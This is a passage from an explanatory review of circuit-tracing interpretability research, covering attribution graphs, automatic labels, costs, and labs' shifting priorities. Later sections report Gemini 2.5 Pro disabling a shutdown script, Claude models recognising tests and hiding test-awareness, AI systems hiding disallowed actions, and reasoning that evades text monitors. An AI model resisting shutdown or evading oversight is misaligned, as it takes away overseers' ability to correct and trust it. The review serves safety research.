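More specific interventions can also distinguish between rival explanations. Ablating a group labelled "Kansas" might make "Topeka" less likely whether the group represents the state or its cities in general, but the swap that produced "Hutchinson" favours the second explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees that swaps of this general kind distinguish between explanations better than ablation does, but points out that an incompatible explanation could score just as high. None of the swap experiments compared groups made from circuit evidence with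 groups made from single-feature labels.

The paper exempts exploratory work from the need for a randomised control, because such work produces hypotheses instead of testing them. Researchers use many automatic labels this way, to decide which features to examine next, and clearer labels help with that even without a control. The control becomes necessary when researchers present label scores as evidence of what the model computes.

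## What circuit explanations have been used for, and what they cost

An accurate label is useful only if it helps someone with a task, such as finding the cause of a bad answer or catching a mistake. Only a few studies have tried circuit explanations on such tasks, and in some of them the graphs were useful without labels.

### Why a model gave harmful medical advice

In 2025, researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, found a prompt that sometimes made Llama 3.1 8B give dangerous advice about medication. Across 150 rewordings of the prompt with similar meanings, the share of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 88.5%. These results didn't show which parts of the model responded to the changes in wording.

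*ADAG*, which groups neurons by their causes and effects, traced a graph for each variant, starting from the model's prediction of the first token of its reply, and sorted the neurons into 20 labelled groups. It then steered one group at a time on the original prompt, either setting the neurons' activations to zero or doubling them. Each time, it generated 50 answers and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether each was harmful and whether it was coherent.

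Without steering, 28% of answers were harmful and about 5% were incoherent. (Transluce had measured only 5.5% harmful answers for this prompt, but with a different judge.) These are the results for five of the groups:

| Group | Neurons | Harmful: set to zero | Harmful: doubled | Incoherent: set to zero | Incoherent: doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pills safety redirect" | 13 | 88% | 20% | 21% | 7% |
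| Group for a critical adjective in the user's complaint | 23 | 12% | 90% | 7% | 13% |
| "urgent medication reminders" | 51 | 0% | 52% | 0% | 9% |
| "medication safety deflection" | 23 | 0% | 38% | 0% | 16% |
| "unsafe pill advice framing" | 38 | 56% | 38% | 12% | 10% |

As its label implies, the first group of neurons helps the model avoid harmful answers. Without it, the rate of harmful answers rises to 88%. The second group has the opposite effect and responds to a word unrelated to medicine. Steering either group towards harmful answers also made more answers incoherent, but incoherence can't explain the rise. For the first group, at least 67% of answers were both harmful and coherent, even if every incoherent answer was also harmful.

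Two other labels are misleading. The label "medication safety deflection" suggests that removing the group would increase harmful answers, but it did not. Removing the "unsafe pill advice framing" group doubled the rate of harmful answers, although its label suggests the rate should fall. This may be because the graphs explain only the first token of the reply. A group could make a cautious opening more likely and still contribute to dangerous advice a few sentences later.

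The developers also compared each group's attribution with the rate of harmful answers across the variants. The correlations were −0.70 for the first group and +0.71 for the second, in line with the steering results. The correlation for "medication safety deflection" was −0.57, which would also lead a reader to expect more harmful answers without the group, and only steering showed that this expectation was wrong.

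The "Urgent medication reminders" group looks like the best target for a fix, since setting it to zero eliminated harmful answers and left every reply coherent. However, the developers think this group supports instruction-following in general, so removing it could make the model less helpful on other prompts. They steered the groups on only one prompt, and they mainly compared the results with the unsteered model instead of with steering random groups of the same size. In Birardi and Paulo's swaps, random features often removed the original answer too, so some of the smaller effects here may come from disturbing the model at all, rather than from the specific groups steered.

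Someone could probably have discovered the adjective's effect with less work by comparing the variants that contain it with those that don't. The circuit adds a short list of neurons that a developer could monitor or change.

### Checking reasoning from the shape of a graph

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs to detect wrong steps in a language model's written reasoning, a method they call circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV). They tested whether the graph behind a wrong step has a different shape from the graph behind a correct one.

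They trained a transcoder for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and built a graph for every reasoning step. They pruned each graph to the parts that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then summarised it as a fixed list of numbers. Some of these describe the whole graph, such as how many features remain and how confident the model is in its next token. Others describe the strength and influence of the features and how many are active in each layer. The rest describe the connections, including how dense they are and whether a few features act as hubs.

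A gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, then learned to predict from these numbers whether a step was wrong. Training it required steps labeled as correct or incorrect. For logic and arithmetic problems, a program could check every step. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a larger Llama model judged the steps, and people reviewed a substantial share of its judgments.

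The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random wrong step gets a higher error score than a random correct one:

| Method | Logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Best method based on output probabilities | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Best method based on changes across layers | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Better of two probes | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

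CRV did best on all three tasks, but it was trained on labelled steps, which gives it an advantage over most of the other methods, which need no such training. The probes are a fairer comparison because they were also trained on labelled steps, and they did little better than guessing. But they used the average of the model's internal vectors over each step, and a probe with a different design might do better.

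Even CRV would raise many false alarms. If set to catch 95% of wrong steps, it would also flag 37% of correct steps in arithmetic and about 80% in the other two tasks. Only 0.2% of the logic steps were wrong, so in 100,000 such steps, CRV would catch 190 of the 200 errors but also flag about 79,000 correct steps.

The classifier doesn't use feature labels, so its success is evidence that circuits are useful, but not that explanations of them are. Labels could help after the classifier has flagged a step, when someone wants to know what went wrong. Zhao and colleagues also report correcting some faulty steps by changing individual transcoder features, in what they describe as exploratory studies.

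The signs of an error differed between kinds of task, so a developer would probably need labelled mistakes from each new domain. Every step also needs its own graph. Zhao and colleagues think the method takes too much computation for routine checking and present it as a scientific instrument.

### Searching for circuits nobody had thought to study

The medical and reasoning studies began with a known problem, but automatic labelling also lets researchers look through many graphs without knowing what to expect. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, narrowed them down to 10 for review, and judged two of those interesting.

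Two in 1,000 is a low yield, but most ordinary sentences probably don't require unusual computation. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of their prompts, which they chose because they expected to learn something from them. Annotating all 1,000 by hand would have taken at least 1,000 hours, so a person would be unlikely to attempt this kind of search.

The number of interesting circuits the search missed is unknown, because the other 990 graphs weren't reviewed. Some could also be missed because of their labels. Patel and colleagues' pipeline described addition circuits with names such as "plus sign" and "digit tokens", and a reviewer looking for unusual mechanisms would probably skip a graph with such labels.

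### A wrong answer traced to one feature

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a case in which tracing led to a specific, testable finding. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions that the researchers gave it. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

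Possible explanations included that the model no longer represented the right answer, or that it represented the answer but suppressed it. The researchers traced how pairs of features affect attention, which standard attribution graphs hold constant. They found that "harm detection" features on earlier tokens interacted with "refusal" features on the current token to lower the attention scores for the correct option, so the heads that would normally select it didn't attend to it.

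The researchers identified a single refusal feature as responsible. Steering against it raised the number of correct answers from about 62 to 120, for an accuracy of 93%. This supports the explanation much better than a plausible label would, because changing one feature reversed most of the effect. However, steering against the feature wouldn't be a good fix, since the feature may well help the model refuse requests it should refuse. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

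In this study, people chose the question, traced the interactions and designed the test. The labels "harm detection" and "refusal" helped them form a hypothesis, but labeling each feature separately could have produced the same labels. The circuit added the connection between the two features and the missing answer.

### What the methods cost

The running costs of the automatic methods are mostly low compared with a researcher's time:

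| Method | Cost of use | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation by hand | 1–2 hours of a researcher's time per graph | Transcoders |
| Label sorting (Patel and colleagues) | Cents per graph | Transcoders |
| Probe prompting (Birardi and Paulo) | 14–24 minutes on one GPU | Cross-layer transcoder |
| *ADAG* | About 9 GPU-seconds of tracing per addition problem | A set of related prompts |
| CircuitLens (Golimblevskaia and colleagues) | Extra passes through the model for up to 100 texts per feature | Transcoders and a large corpus |

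The figure for ADAG comes from tracing 10,000 sums, which took six hours on four GPUs. Longer prompts would take more time, and the figure doesn't include writing and scoring the descriptions. The methods also explain different things. Label sorting and probe prompting explain one graph, ADAG explains a set of prompts, and CircuitLens explains one feature at a time.

Labelling a whole dictionary with CircuitLens is expensive. At 100 texts per feature, labelling 2 million features would mean tracing up to 200 million texts. Ordinary activation-based labels for the same features would cost about $400 at the price Paulo and colleagues estimated in 2024. It would make more sense to use CircuitLens only on the features in an important graph. A graph with 55 features would require tracing at most 5,500 texts.

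For most of these methods, the largest expense is training the transcoders. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, Ameisen and colleagues' estimates come to about $630 for a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B and $11,400 for a larger one for Gemma 2 9B. People who study the same public model can share the expense. The $630 transcoder would cost about nine cents per graph if it were used for 7,000 graphs.

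A company that wants to examine each new version of its own model can't spread the cost as widely. A transcoder imitates one particular set of weights, so the company would have to retrain it for each version or check that the old one still works. Frontier models are also far larger than Gemma 2 9B. Graphs made of neurons avoid the expense of training transcoders.

### Why two large teams changed their priorities

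Two of the teams that did most to develop these methods have moved towards work with more immediate uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on concrete tasks.

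The team gives two main reasons. First, models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising when they are being tested. Second, the team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, its own and other people's. It found that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that write long chains of reasoning and use tools in complex environments.

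Google DeepMind is particularly critical of learned dictionaries. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, and later concluded that it had learned little from this measure. No one knew how much error was acceptable or what a lower error would allow researchers to do. The remaining error "shows no signs of going away", and the team found that transcoders have similar strengths and weaknesses. The team also names self-repair as an obstacle. When researchers remove one part of a model, other parts can compensate for it, as the backup head in Llama did.

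The post recommends starting with the simplest method that might work, but it also says attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who already has cross-layer transcoders and can make graphs easily. It credits cross-layer transcoders with the discovery that models sometimes plan ahead. The team thinks reverse-engineering should continue as one approach among several, and that its results should have to prove useful on real tasks.

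Anthropic's change matters even more for this line of research, because its team developed attribution graphs. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly focused in the past on decomposing models into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun work on describing models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

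Inspecting activations directly has become more urgent, partly because a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor models only by reading their text could miss more. Developers also need to find out why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take.

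Circuit tracing is difficult to use for finding the cause of an agent's bad decision, because an attribution graph explains only a single token. An agent may write tens of thousands of tokens before it does something harmful, and an investigator would first have to work out which of them to explain. Because each token also becomes part of the agent's later input, an explanation of the whole episode would have to connect many graphs, which the labelling methods described so far don't do.

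### Cheaper ways to do the same job

A simpler method was enough for several problems in the two teams' recent work. Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour when it ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed this awareness with a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. According to Google DeepMind, SAE features did no better than the simple vector, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

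In Google DeepMind's own example, the researchers didn't need access to the model's activations. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

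Google DeepMind recommends collecting examples of a known concept and using them to train a probe or make a steering vector. Contrary to the team's expectations, probes built from SAE features mostly did not work better on unfamiliar data. The team still finds SAEs useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. Similarly, a circuit graph is worth building when someone has no specific hypothesis or wants to know how one concept leads to another, but a monitor that only has to recognise harmful text doesn't need one.

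Using single neurons can take even fewer resources because they need neither a dictionary nor labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches but less well than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered by further training. Part of the benefit of a circuit-based label may therefore come from adding a neuron's effect to its description, which doesn't require tracing a whole graph.

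Another alternative doesn't use features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another copy to reconstruct the vector from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this, and other methods supported these findings. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require true descriptions, so an auditor has to check them, as with any automatic label. The descriptions also don't show which earlier parts of the model produced the vector.

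### The case for continuing

Cammarata makes the strongest recent defence of circuit research but rejects learned dictionaries, arguing that the field turned to them because it misread its early evidence. InceptionV1, an image model that shaped the idea of superposition, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If this is right, researchers could study a network's neurons and connections directly, and use many AI agents to test explanations.

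Such a change would remove the need to train transcoders, as well as the error that Google DeepMind regards as a permanent obstacle. However, the InceptionV1 result concerns whether people can understand individual neurons. It doesn't show that they can understand a circuit of thousands of neurons, or that understanding one would answer a safety question better than a probe. The language-model estimates are also more preliminary than the image results.

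Circuits may also improve simpler methods, such as steering. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes work on using a feature's downstream connections to predict whether steering it will change the model's behaviour. Researchers could then use these connections to choose a feature to steer without explaining the whole graph.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued more broadly that nobody can reliably predict the uses of an important scientific discovery before making it, and that favouring work that should be useful within ten years therefore steers people away from important contributions. The Google DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. The team still thinks the field needs somewhat more practical work than it has now, because many researchers find basic science more appealing and probably put too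 much effort into it.
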